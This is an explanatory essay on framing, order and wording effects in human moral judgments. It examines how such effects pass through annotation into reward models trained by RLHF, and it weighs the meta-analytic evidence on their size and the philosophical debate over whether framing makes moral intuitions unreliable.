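# Framing effects in human moral judgment and whether value learning should keep or correct them

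## What is a framing effect, and how can it enter a system that learns from human judgments?

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how a case is presented, while the facts of the case stay the same. In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this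 group, 22% chose the sure option.

Subtraction shows that the two pairs of programmes match. Saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 dead, and the gambles are the same gamble. Yet a majority of about five to two in favour of the sure option turned into a majority of about seven to two against it. (The groups contained different people, so the figures show shares moving, not individuals changing their minds.)

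Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risky options. It holds that people value an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost adds less than the one before. The wording sets the reference point. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the felt value of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives. If the reference point is 600 expected deaths, saving 200 lives for certain is worth about 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the sure option looks better. If the reference point is no deaths, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3, so the gamble looks better. The full theory also adjusts how much weight people give to each probability, which this example leaves out.

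Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's conception of a problem, which depends partly on the problem's wording and partly on the person's norms and habits. "Frame" now usually means one of several ways of presenting the same case, options or question. If people reach a different verdict when fifteen workers are on a railway track instead of five, that is not a framing effect, because the facts have changed.

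Framing effects violate invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions, or equivalent ways of asking, receive the same judgment. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) ranked the main assumptions behind the standard theory of rational choice by how hard they are to give up, and put invariance at the top because every theorist had accepted it. Theorists usually build it into their notation instead of stating it as an axiom. In the 1981 paper's analogy, which of two mountains looks taller should not depend on where the viewer stands. The 1986 paper treats two descriptions as equivalent if the decision-maker would, on reflection, regard them as descriptions of one problem. Particular cases are still open to argument, and some psychologists argue that readers take "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" to mean slightly different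 things.

### Kinds of frame

Valence framing describes the same outcome by its good side or its bad side, as in the disease problem. It can affect choices based on realistic statistics as well as gambles with round numbers. In a study of lung cancer treatment that Tversky and Kahneman discuss, people read such statistics on surgery and radiation. When the statistics were presented as survival rates, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they were presented as death rates.

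Wording is the broader category and includes any rephrasing that keeps the facts the same. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one set of individuals or another would die, using "kill" for half the participants and "save" for the other half. The answers differed strongly even though the outcomes were identical. This overlaps with valence, but "kill" also draws attention to what the agent does, unlike "400 people will die".

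An order effect is a change in a person's judgment of a case caused by what they judged or saw before it. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers and other academics about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. Participants rated diverting it on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating was 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it came after a case of pushing or dropping a person into the boxcar's path. The average moved from mildly good to mildly bad even though the wording of the case was the same.

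How a question is asked can affect people's judgments as much as how the case is described. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic distinguishes description invariance from procedure invariance, which requires different methods of asking to give the same ranking. In one of his examples, researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, one of which saves more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% chose that programme. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive. For example, if the missing number was the larger programme's cost of $55 million, anyone who filled in a lower figure implied that the programme was not worth $55 million. By this measure, only 4% of the answers favoured the programme that saves more lives.

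Effects of this last kind are easy to overcount, because two questions that look alike may differ in meaning. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, had 660 people judge acts that do a smaller wrong to prevent a larger harm. People gave harsher verdicts when asked whether the agent *should* do the act, or whether it was the *best action*, than when asked whether it was wrong, blameworthy, unacceptable or impermissible. Telling them that the act was illegal changed the "impermissible" ratings more than the others. That looks more like sensitivity to the word's connection with rules than a failure of invariance. Even so, a researcher who treats the terms as synonyms will get different data depending on which one they use.

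*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) estimates the pooled difference between framings at 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. The effect in the disease problem is therefore larger than average.

### From judgments to a reward

Value learning means inferring from human choices, ratings or statements what an AI system should aim at. The attraction is that people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write down the rule they are using. The dominant method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the philosopher Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

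1. Annotators, the people who supply the judgments, rank different outputs of a model by some criterion such as harmfulness.
2. If several annotators judged the same output, the developers combine their answers, for example by majority.
3. The developers use these records, the preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that gives any possible output a score.
4. They then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, so that it produces outputs that score higher.

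Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. They use the same preference data, so any flaws in the data affect them too.

To get from comparisons to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how a person's choices relate to what the person values. The usual one is a logistic choice rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

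P(A over B) is the probability that a person picks option A over option B. The rewards r(A) and r(B) represent how good that person considers each option, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably people pick the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come to pick the higher-reward option nearly every time. With β = 1, a person picks A 50% of the time if the two rewards are equal, and about 73% of the time if r(A) is higher by 1.

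In training, the developer runs the rule backwards, using how often people picked A (P) to solve for the reward gap, r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) ln(P/(1 − P)). Choices alone cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, since doubling β and halving every gap fits the same choices equally well, so developers normally fix β at a constant.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from the true rewards as random noise of the same strength everywhere. Random noise averages out as data accumulate, but the effect of a frame does not, because it pushes most people the same way.

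As a numerical example, we can treat the students' answers to the disease problem as preference data, set β = 1, and have a reward model learn how much better the sure option is than the gamble, from data that don't record which wording the students read.

| Preference data | Share choosing the sure option | Learned r(sure) − r(gamble) |
|---|---|---|
| All lives-saved wording | 72% | +0.94 |
| All lives-lost wording | 22% | −1.27 |
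| Half and half | 47% | −0.12 |
| Four-fifths lives-saved, one-fifth lives-lost | 62% | +0.49 |

The entry in the top row is ln(72/28), and the others are calculated the same way. A model trained on the lives-saved wording learns that certainty is clearly better when lives are at stake, while one trained on the lives-lost wording learns that it is clearly worse. A model trained on an even mixture learns that the two programmes are nearly tied, although neither group of students was close to indifferent. The sign flips when the lives-saved wording makes up 56% of the data, so whoever sets the mix decides which programme the model will favour, probably without knowing it.

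Adding more annotators would not remove the framing effect. With 152 answers the standard error on the +0.94 is about 0.18, and with 15,200 it would be about 0.018. That would only be a more precise estimate of what people say when they read about lives saved.

### Two routes into training

A frame can reach the learned system through the text the model sees or through how the developers collected the judgments. These two routes work differently enough to need separate names.

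A frame can enter through the text of a user's message. For example, a user might describe the disease problem to a chatbot in terms of deaths and ask for advice, and annotators then compare a reply that recommends the sure programme with one that recommends the gamble. The annotators read "400 people will die", and the reward model receives the same words because the user's message is part of its input. It can therefore learn a different gap between the two replies' scores for each frame, about +0.94 when the message speaks of lives saved and −1.27 when it speaks of lives lost. A chatbot trained on these scores will lean towards caution or towards the gamble depending on the user's wording. The reward model has made no statistical error, since it correctly predicts the annotators' judgments in both frames.

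In the instrument route, the frame comes from the annotation instrument, meaning the screens, instructions, question wording, answer options and presentation order that developers use to collect judgments. Suppose the user's message is neutral, but a panel on the annotator's screen summarizes each reply by the number of people who would die. The annotators lean towards the gamble, as the students did. The reward model is trained on the message, the replies and the verdicts but not the panel, so it can attach the −1.27 only to the gamble itself, and the panel's effect is stored as if it were one of the annotators' values.

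Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of influence hidden context, meaning anything that affects the annotations but is not an input to the reward model. Who the annotator is counts as hidden context, and so does the day of the week if it affects anyone's answers. They proved that ordinary preference learning, given unlimited data, ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, averaged over the hidden context. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote in which each wording is weighted by its number of rows in the dataset. The standard set-up they start from also rules out order effects by assuming that a comparison comes out the same whichever option the annotator sees first.

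Frames of this kind can come from ordinary features of an annotation task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions and interface design among the things that human judgments vary with, along with culture, expertise and fatigue. Coyne notes that tiny differences in question wording can change answers substantially. In Coyne's examples, an annotator might be asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" or whether the system should be able to produce the output at all. Both questions could feed a score labelled "offensiveness". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, trace the problem to the usually unstated assumptions that each annotator has a preference about the output and that the task captures it. They grant that these assumptions are reasonable for many comparisons, especially where one answer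 is plainly better. The assumptions are less reasonable for contested moral questions, where annotators may have no latent preference, meaning a preference behind their answers that doesn't depend on the frame.

The two routes also require different tests. Rewording the prompts exposes a frame that came in through the text, because the model's answers shift, but it misses one that came in through the instrument. A chatbot trained on the deaths-panel data may recommend the gamble under every wording a tester tries, and so appear invariant, even though data from a different panel would have led it to give the opposite advice just as consistently. Testers can detect this only by varying the instrument and asking the annotators again.

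Horter and colleagues write that biased judgments become embedded in the reward model, and that the language model may then reproduce or even amplify them. A system *inherits* a framing effect when it shows roughly the same shift as its annotators or, in the instrument route, when it keeps the answer that one frame produced. It *amplifies* the effect when its shift is larger, which optimisation can cause without any extra bias. Among the students, 72% chose the sure option under one wording and 22% under the other, a gap of 50 percentage points. A chatbot that always picks the higher-scoring reply will recommend the sure option every time under the first wording and never under the second, a gap of 100 points. Developers usually restrain the optimisation, so real systems need not go that far.

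*Correcting* a framing effect means making the system's shift smaller than the annotators', or moving a stored answer away from the one that a single frame produced. For some biases, it is clear where to move the answer because the question has a right one. Horter and colleagues use test questions of this kind, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The disease problem has no right answer. Invariance requires only that the two wordings get the same verdict, so +0.94, −1.27 and −0.12 would all satisfy it.

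## How much do wording and order change people's moral judgments?

A system can only learn a framing effect that its annotators show, so the size of these effects in people matters. Valence framing has the most evidence. McDonald and colleagues searched three databases for experiments that presented the same moral case in a positive frame and a negative one. They kept 109 of 3,613 articles, containing 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The two frames had to have the same expected value, and the judgment had to concern a moral matter such as harm, fairness or dishonesty. They included decisions about someone else's surgery but not about one's own.

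Most of the experiments were between-subjects, meaning each group of people saw a different frame. The pooled difference across these experiments was 0.50 standard deviations (d = 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57).

If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split overall, an effect of d = 0.50 means that about 60% of people agree in one frame and 40% in the other. The same effect moves fewer people when opinion is lopsided. If 90% agree in one frame, about 78% agree in the other. An average framing effect can therefore reverse the majority on a close question, but it doesn't overturn a strong consensus. The original disease problem had a larger effect, with a d of about 1.2.

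### How far to trust the average

McDonald and colleagues found clear signs of publication bias. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and suspiciously many results just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. They corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the effects are spread symmetrically around the average. This added 93 studies, and the estimated effect fell to 0.22. On an evenly split question, that is about 55% against 45%.

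The corrected figure of 0.22 depends on unpublished studies that may not exist. Trim-and-fill assumes that such studies explain the lopsided results, but small studies can also find larger effects for other reasons, such as a cleaner set-up. It is safer to treat 0.22 as evidence that 0.50 is probably too high than as an estimate of the effect.

The effect also varies a lot around this average. Given the spread McDonald and colleagues report, the true effect would fall between about 0.2 and 0.8 in two-thirds of settings. They tested several possible reasons. Students and non-students did not differ significantly, and online and laboratory studies gave almost identical results. The effect was 0.51 in scenarios with lives at risk and 0.43 in those without, but the difference was not significant, and only 25 effect sizes came from the latter.

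The average effect size varied by scenario, from 0.55 for the original disease problem to 0.46 for all others. However, many of the others were the disease problem with different numbers or another catastrophe, so 207 of the 243 effect sizes came from the problem or a close variant. The published averages imply roughly 0.3 for the remaining 36, although this estimate ignores how the statistical model weighted the studies. We therefore know much more about how people respond to one puzzle about risky rescues than about valence framing in moral judgment generally.

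### Order effects

Petrinovich and O'Neill studied the order of cases as well as "kill" and "save" wording. In 1996, they found that earlier cases could change people's verdicts on Switch, the trolley dilemma about diverting the runaway vehicle onto the sidetrack. The verdicts changed only when the earlier cases were similar.

Later experiments compared Switch with Push, also called Footbridge, in which someone stops the trolley by pushing a person into its path. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) tabulates one of these experiments, by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello. When Switch came first, 94% of people found turning the trolley acceptable, compared with 78% when Push came first. Acceptance of pushing barely changed, at 46% and 48%.

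Order has a small effect on judgments of Push, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman could detect because they had about 1,400 participants. People rated pushing 5.5 out of 7 for badness when it came first and 5.2 when it came second (d = 0.18). The effect on Switch was much larger (d = 0.62), so order also affects whether people see a moral difference between the two cases. Only 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, but 45% did when Push came first. A researcher testing whether people distinguish killing as a means from killing as a side effect would get quite different answers from the two orders.

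One explanation, from Wiegmann and Waldmann, is that Switch is more ambiguous than Push. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018), the five people in Push cannot survive unless the man dies, whereas the diverted trolley in Switch might conceivably stop before it hits anyone. On this account, people's judgments of an ambiguous case shift toward their verdict on a clear case presented just before it, while their judgments of a clear case don't change.

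Leloup and colleagues tested whether order affects judgments of everyday harms, such as a worker putting a heavy box on a shelf above a colleague. They asked participants how wrong the act was and how much punishment it deserved, reasoning that punishment is the more ambiguous question. The order of the two questions affected punishment ratings but not wrongness ratings. In another experiment they changed only the order of the facts within each story, and the effects were tiny. On a punishment scale from 0 to 6, participants gave people who meant harm an average of 3.86 when the story mentioned the intention last and 3.74 when it mentioned the intention before the outcome.

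Order effects also occur in decisions about legal cases, where an early ruling can become a precedent. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 1,023 participants. In the first, people played a judge deciding whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life on the premises so that others could receive his organs. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 62% granted the application, compared with 39% when it followed the depression case. Most people refused the depression application in either order.

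In the next two studies, judgments shifted in the opposite direction. Participants acted as jurors in cases of starving sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate. In one case, the crew drew lots and the captain lost. In the other, the captain and the mate secretly chose the apprentice and killed him. Jurors who had already considered the case with the lots were harsher on the men who killed the apprentice. In the third study, 92% of them convicted, against 71% of jurors who saw the apprentice's case alone. Seeing the first case moved jurors' verdicts on the second further from their verdicts on the first, which is hard to explain if people are just trying to look consistent.

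Troop and Lagnado suspected that the lottery made jurors notice a fairer alternative. To test this, they had a prosecutor point out, in the apprentice's case, that the men could have drawn lots. The conviction rate was 75%, not significantly different from 71%. So either the explanation is wrong, or reading a sentence about a lottery doesn't affect jurors the way judging a case with one does. In the second study, 61% of the jurors said the first case had not influenced them. Some order effects may be reasonable updating, since one case can bring out a consideration that matters in the next.

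### Are philosophers any better?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups, even though philosophers know the trolley cases and many of them teach the arguments. The order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. After seeing the cases in one order, 62% of them accepted that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% after the other order.

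In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers more opportunity to use their expertise. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and delayed the question by 15 seconds. These participants spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the others did, but their order effects were no smaller.

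Expertise in philosophy did not remove the effect of valence framing either. Among philosophers who saw a disease-type problem first, 79% chose the risky option with the "die" wording and 32% with the "saved" wording, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. These effect sizes, around 1.0 or more, are well above the meta-analytic average, and the study was far too large for the result to be a small-sample fluke. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues, or who said they already had stable opinions about them, did no better. Ethics specialists appeared to show larger order effects than other philosophers, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

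The effect on general principles held up less well. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers accepted the principle about means and side effects in one order and 62% in the other, with no detectable difference between the two. Order reliably shifts verdicts on some cases, but it remains unclear whether it also shifts the principles people draw from those cases.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report a somewhat better result for philosophers. They tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople in a preregistered experiment. Disease-type framing affected both groups' judgments. In another case, a man could save five swimmers by drawing a shark towards himself, but the shark would kill a fisherman in its way. Laypeople were more favourable when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed, while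 philosophers showed no significant effect. Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as a genuine advantage, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the groups differ. Across all five cases, the difference in effect size between the groups was not significant, and Horvath and Wiegmann granted in a reply to a reader that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several effects.

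### "Wrong", "forbidden" or "permitted"

Changing the moral term in the question usually does less than changing the order of the cases. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had 740 people rate 15 acts on a nine-point scale of disapproval. Each participant saw one of four adjectives throughout, and half of them saw it with "morally" in front. Average disapproval was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy".

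The choice of term made no detectable difference in three of the six types of case: deception, moral luck (such as a drunk driver who does or doesn't hit someone) and a comparison of harmful acts with merely offensive ones. Wording most clearly affected judgments of disgusting behaviour and victimless taboo acts. Adding "morally" lowered disapproval of disgusting eating from 4.09 to 3.37, perhaps because people who find something revolting hesitate to call it a moral failing. Even then, average verdicts stayed on the same side of the midpoint.

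The same experiment presented trolley cases in two orders. Average disapproval of these cases was 3.73 when the sidetrack case came first and 4.90 when it came last. This 1.17-point gap is about three times the largest overall gap between adjectives.

O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different moral terms. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal objected that the study had still found an effect of wording, though a small one, and that all participants had seen the types of case in the same order, which could have affected their answers. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal themselves found that "should" and "best action" draw harsher ratings. But when they grouped the data by dilemma instead of by participant, adding the choice of term to their statistical model did not improve its fit, and the special link between "impermissible" and legality did not appear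 either. They cite a trolley study by Gold, Pulford and Colman that found the opposite for "should": more people thought that the trolley should be diverted than thought it permissible to divert it.

These experiments suggest that near-synonyms such as "wrong" and "inappropriate" are mostly interchangeable, but that asking what someone *should do* is different from asking what is *permissible*, and nobody can reliably predict which question will get harsher answers. O'Hara and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of attitude surveys in which people were reluctant to "forbid" things that they would readily "not allow". Larger changes to the task can have larger effects. Sager and co-authors found that the ranking of two acts can reverse when people judge them side by side instead of separately.

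### How many individuals change their minds?

None of the percentages so far shows how many people's verdicts depend on the frame. A between-subjects experiment records each person's answer in only one frame, so it can't show how that person would have answered in the other. Many different patterns of individual change can produce the same two group percentages.

In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure option when the wording described lives saved, and 22% chose it when the wording described lives lost. These results fit two possibilities equally well. In the first, 22% would choose the sure option under either wording, 28% would never choose it, and the remaining 50% would follow the wording. In the second, 72% would choose it only when they read about lives saved and another 22% only when they read about lives lost, so 94% would change their answer.

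If a share p of people give a particular judgment under one framing and a share q give it under another, the proportion who would change their judgment is at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. The table applies this to several results. The lying result comes from an experiment by Haidt and Baron, which Demaree-Cotton describes, about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. People judged the same lie told to a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend, in one order or the reverse.

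| Judgment | Shares in the two frames or orders | Fewest who would change | Most who would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sure option is better (disease problem) | 72% and 22% | 50% | 94% |
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% and 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Turning the trolley is acceptable | 94% and 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Any evenly split question with an effect of 0.22 | 55% and 45% | 10% | 100% |

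The bottom row is the hardest to interpret. A small average effect could mean that nine in ten people are unaffected by the frame, or that everyone is sensitive to it but the effects nearly cancel because people shift in opposite directions. When most people agree, as with turning the trolley, there is less room for opposing shifts to go unnoticed.

In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argued that between-subjects designs cannot measure the extent of the problem, so they tested four types of moral framing effect by giving both frames to the same people. They concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues found a pooled effect of 0.67 across 19 articles with within-subjects results on valence framing. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.50 because it divides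 by the spread of people's individual changes rather than the spread of their answers.

A weakness of within-subjects designs is that the first frame can influence the answer to the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants each saw two disease-type problems, one in each wording. On the second problem, their choices shifted towards those of people who had seen the opposite wording first, so the wording effect looked smaller. Waiting between the two questions can reduce this carry-over, but then some people will change their answers for reasons unrelated to framing.

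### The noise level

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured how often people change their moral judgments when asked again. They gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, a character could sacrifice one person to save five, and participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it. Only the characters' names changed between sessions, and each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so neither framing nor order could explain a change in judgment.

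On the second rating, 49% of answers were different. More importantly, 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The reversal rate ranged from 8% for a dilemma about a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs to 20% for one labelled Gas. Another 11% of answers moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. The average reversal covered 3.6 points on a scale where the largest possible move is 6, so these were not just small shifts around the middle. More than half of participants (54%) reversed at least one verdict, so the reversals did not come from only a few careless people.

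Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought most of the participants back a third time to see whether people had good reasons for changing their verdicts, which would make the changes less troubling. Those who had changed a verdict once were more likely to change it again, which would be surprising if they had thought it over and settled on a better answer. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the cases. Some of the rest may be measurement error, such as misreading a case or clicking carelessly, but anyone collecting moral judgments will have errors like these in their data too.

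Some people's verdicts change between sessions even when the frame doesn't, so any count of individual flips has to be compared with that baseline. Suppose a researcher shows people one frame this week and another the next, and 20% of verdicts cross the midpoint of the scale. If about 14% would have crossed with the same frame, changing it added roughly six percentage points. A good study would question everyone twice but change the frame for only half of them, so that the other half shows how often verdicts change anyway.

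Comparisons between groups don't have this problem, because random changes roughly cancel out and can't turn 72% into 22%. The gaps between groups are therefore good evidence that framing has an effect, though they don't reliably show how many people it affects.

### Does framing make moral judgments unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of several of the studies above, uses framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. According to Demaree-Cotton, his 2008 argument starts from the premise that an intuition needs independent support if people form it in circumstances where intuitions are unreliable and they ought to know this. Intuitions that are subject to framing are unreliable, because contradictory verdicts on the same case cannot both be correct. Experiments have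 found framing effects in many circumstances, and we ought to know about them, so our intuitions in those circumstances need support from inference.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but disputes the second. Almost no source of belief is perfectly reliable, not even eyesight, so framing makes moral judgments unreliable only if it changes them often enough. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error would be too high, but he had not calculated the actual chance from the experiments.

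She subtracted the percentage of people who gave a verdict in one frame from the percentage who gave it in the other. If 90% call an act right in one frame and 20% do in the other, she infers that the frame determines the verdict of 70%, and that the other 30% would have answered the same way in either frame. Across about 30 statistically significant effects, she estimated that an average of 80% of people would not have changed their verdict. She thinks this is probably reliable enough for initial justification, which later evidence could still overturn. She also expects ordinary moral beliefs to be more reliable than beliefs about strange dilemmas, since research outside ethics suggests that strongly held attitudes resist framing.

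McDonald and colleagues object that she left out many published studies, and that the difference between two groups is not the probability that a frame determines a randomly chosen person's judgment. The second objection is right. That difference is the smallest proportion of people who could have changed their judgment, so her 80% is the largest proportion who could have kept it. It is the true figure only if nobody moves against the general trend, which she assumes in an aside on the mathematics without giving evidence. In one of the results she uses, 70% of people judged killing as a side effect and killing as a means to be morally equivalent when the cases came in one order, and 54% did in the other order. She counts 84% as unchanged, but the data are consistent with anything from 24% to 84%.

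The objection about missing studies is weaker than it seems. McDonald and colleagues say their larger collection shows moral intuitions to be less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. But an effect of 0.50 on an evenly split question is a gap of about 20 percentage points, so her method would again give 80% of judgments unchanged. With the corrected effect of 0.22, it would give 90%. The two collections also measure largely different things. Most of her results concern order, and she excluded the disease problem because people in it choose a programme rather than evaluate one morally. About 85% of the results in the larger collection come from that problem and its variants.

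Demaree-Cotton's case is also helped by the fact that a person whose verdict depends on the frame is still right in one of the two frames. If both frames are equally common, framing that determines 20% of verdicts makes about 10% of them wrong. It would have to determine 90% to make 45% wrong, which is Sinnott-Armstrong's figure. Among the results in the table, only the upper limits for the disease problem and the hypothetical even split are that high. But several frames can affect a real judgment at once. If valence, order and question wording each independently determined 20% of verdicts, about half of all verdicts would depend on at least one of them. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this possibility and notes that nobody had tested how frames combine.

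These experiments, most of which use dilemmas that people find hard, therefore don't show that moral intuitions are unreliable in general. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument does hold for particular cases. If the majority verdict on a case changes with the wording or with what came before it, as it does with the disease problem and the multiple sclerosis application, a single answer is weak evidence of what people think about that case. Demaree-Cotton's reply defends judgments that most people share in every frame tested, but her 80% should not be used as an estimate of how many people are unaffected by framing.

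## When is a framing effect a mistake, and when does it reveal a value?

The facts of the disease problem were the same for both groups of students, so something else made their answers differ. The wording may have distorted their judgment, given them information, brought a moral reason to mind, or drawn out one of several intuitions they already had. Researchers have defended all four explanations, sometimes for this same experiment. A developer using the students' answers as training data would need to treat the answers differently depending on which explanation is right, even though the percentages would be the same.

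### The frame distorts the judgment

Tversky and Kahneman treat the shift as a mistake because nothing about the disease makes either wording's reference point correct. Even the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who defends some framing effects as rational, counts this one as an error. People in such experiments usually don't notice that the options are equivalent, and they tend to revise their answers when someone points it out.

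For a value learner, a distortion is an error of unknown size. In the earlier example, the learned gap was +0.94 with the lives-saved wording and −1.27 with the other. The students' real gap may have been zero, with both wordings distorting their answers, or it may have been +0.94, with only the wording about deaths misleading them. The data fit both explanations equally well, so a developer who knows that a mistake occurred still doesn't know which answers to correct.

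### The frame carries information

A speaker's choice between two ways of describing something can be evidence. In their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie discuss research teams whose record a speaker can report as a success rate or a failure rate. People allocate more money to a team when they read about its successes. But speakers are more likely to mention a team's successes when the team generally impresses them, so the listener learns something from the wording as well as the figure.

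Suppose half of a company's teams are strong and half are weak, but all have the same success rate so far. Managers describe a strong team by its successes 80% of the time and a weak team 40% of the time, and otherwise describe the team by its failures. A listener who hears about successes should put the chance that the team is strong at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. A listener who hears about failures should put it at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Giving more money to a team described by its successes is therefore sensible, even though the two descriptions are arithmetically the same.

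Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker used. They argue that a framing effect counts against people's rationality only if the frames are information equivalent. Checking this requires studying how people talk, whereas reading the two sentences is usually enough to check whether they are logically equivalent.

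In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it is no evidence of the team's quality. Listeners who infer something from it are following a habit that is usually sound but fails in the laboratory. When a chatbot's user describes a plan by its risks, that choice may well reveal something about the plan or the user, and a good adviser would take it into account. But when a developer writes one template for ten thousand annotation tasks, its wording is no evidence about any particular case. Annotators may still read something into it, and the reward model then learns their unsupported conclusion.

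The psychologist David Mandel proposed that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". If so, the sure option is better in the first wording than in the second, and the students' reversal makes sense. When Mandel asked people how they had understood such numbers, 64% chose "at least" and 30% chose "exactly".

Mandel then added the word "exactly" to the options. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option when it described lives saved and 26% when it described deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each group the reduction was not statistically significant. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) reports a replication with about 98 people per group, which found a strong framing effect despite the added word. It also reports that a colleague, Uri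 Simonsohn, runs a version with "exactly" in class each year. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people and 25% when it was described as letting 400 die. Mandel disputed the replication. Many people may well read the numbers as minimums, but the framing effect seems to persist when the wording excludes that reading.

People can also pick up an implication and reject it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (*How syntax promotes stereotypes*, 2026) gave 597 Americans a news report that girls and boys do equally well at mathematics. Half read that girls do just as well as boys, which implicitly makes boys the standard, and half read the reverse. The researchers then asked which gender is naturally more skilled, and which part of the report had most influenced the answer. Among people who did not cite the comparison, 77% picked boys when boys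 were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did cite it, the figures were 51% and 29%.

Participants also took a separate test of whether they could work out a writer's beliefs from this kind of sentence. Those who had followed the frame, by picking the group in the standard position, scored better on average, 80% against 70%. A developer who screened out annotators for being sensitive to such wording would therefore lose some of the more perceptive ones. But the implication these participants had picked up was a stereotype that the report itself contradicted, so a frame can convey information that a learner should ignore.

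### The frame brings a moral reason into view

Bermúdez argues that some framing effects persist even when people know that the different descriptions refer to the same outcome. He calls a person's preferences *quasi-cyclical* if she prefers an outcome o framed one way, F₁(o), to an alternative A, and prefers A to the same outcome framed another way, F₂(o), while knowing that the outcome is the same. Ordinary cyclical preferences involve three different options, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever one the person picks, she would rather have another.

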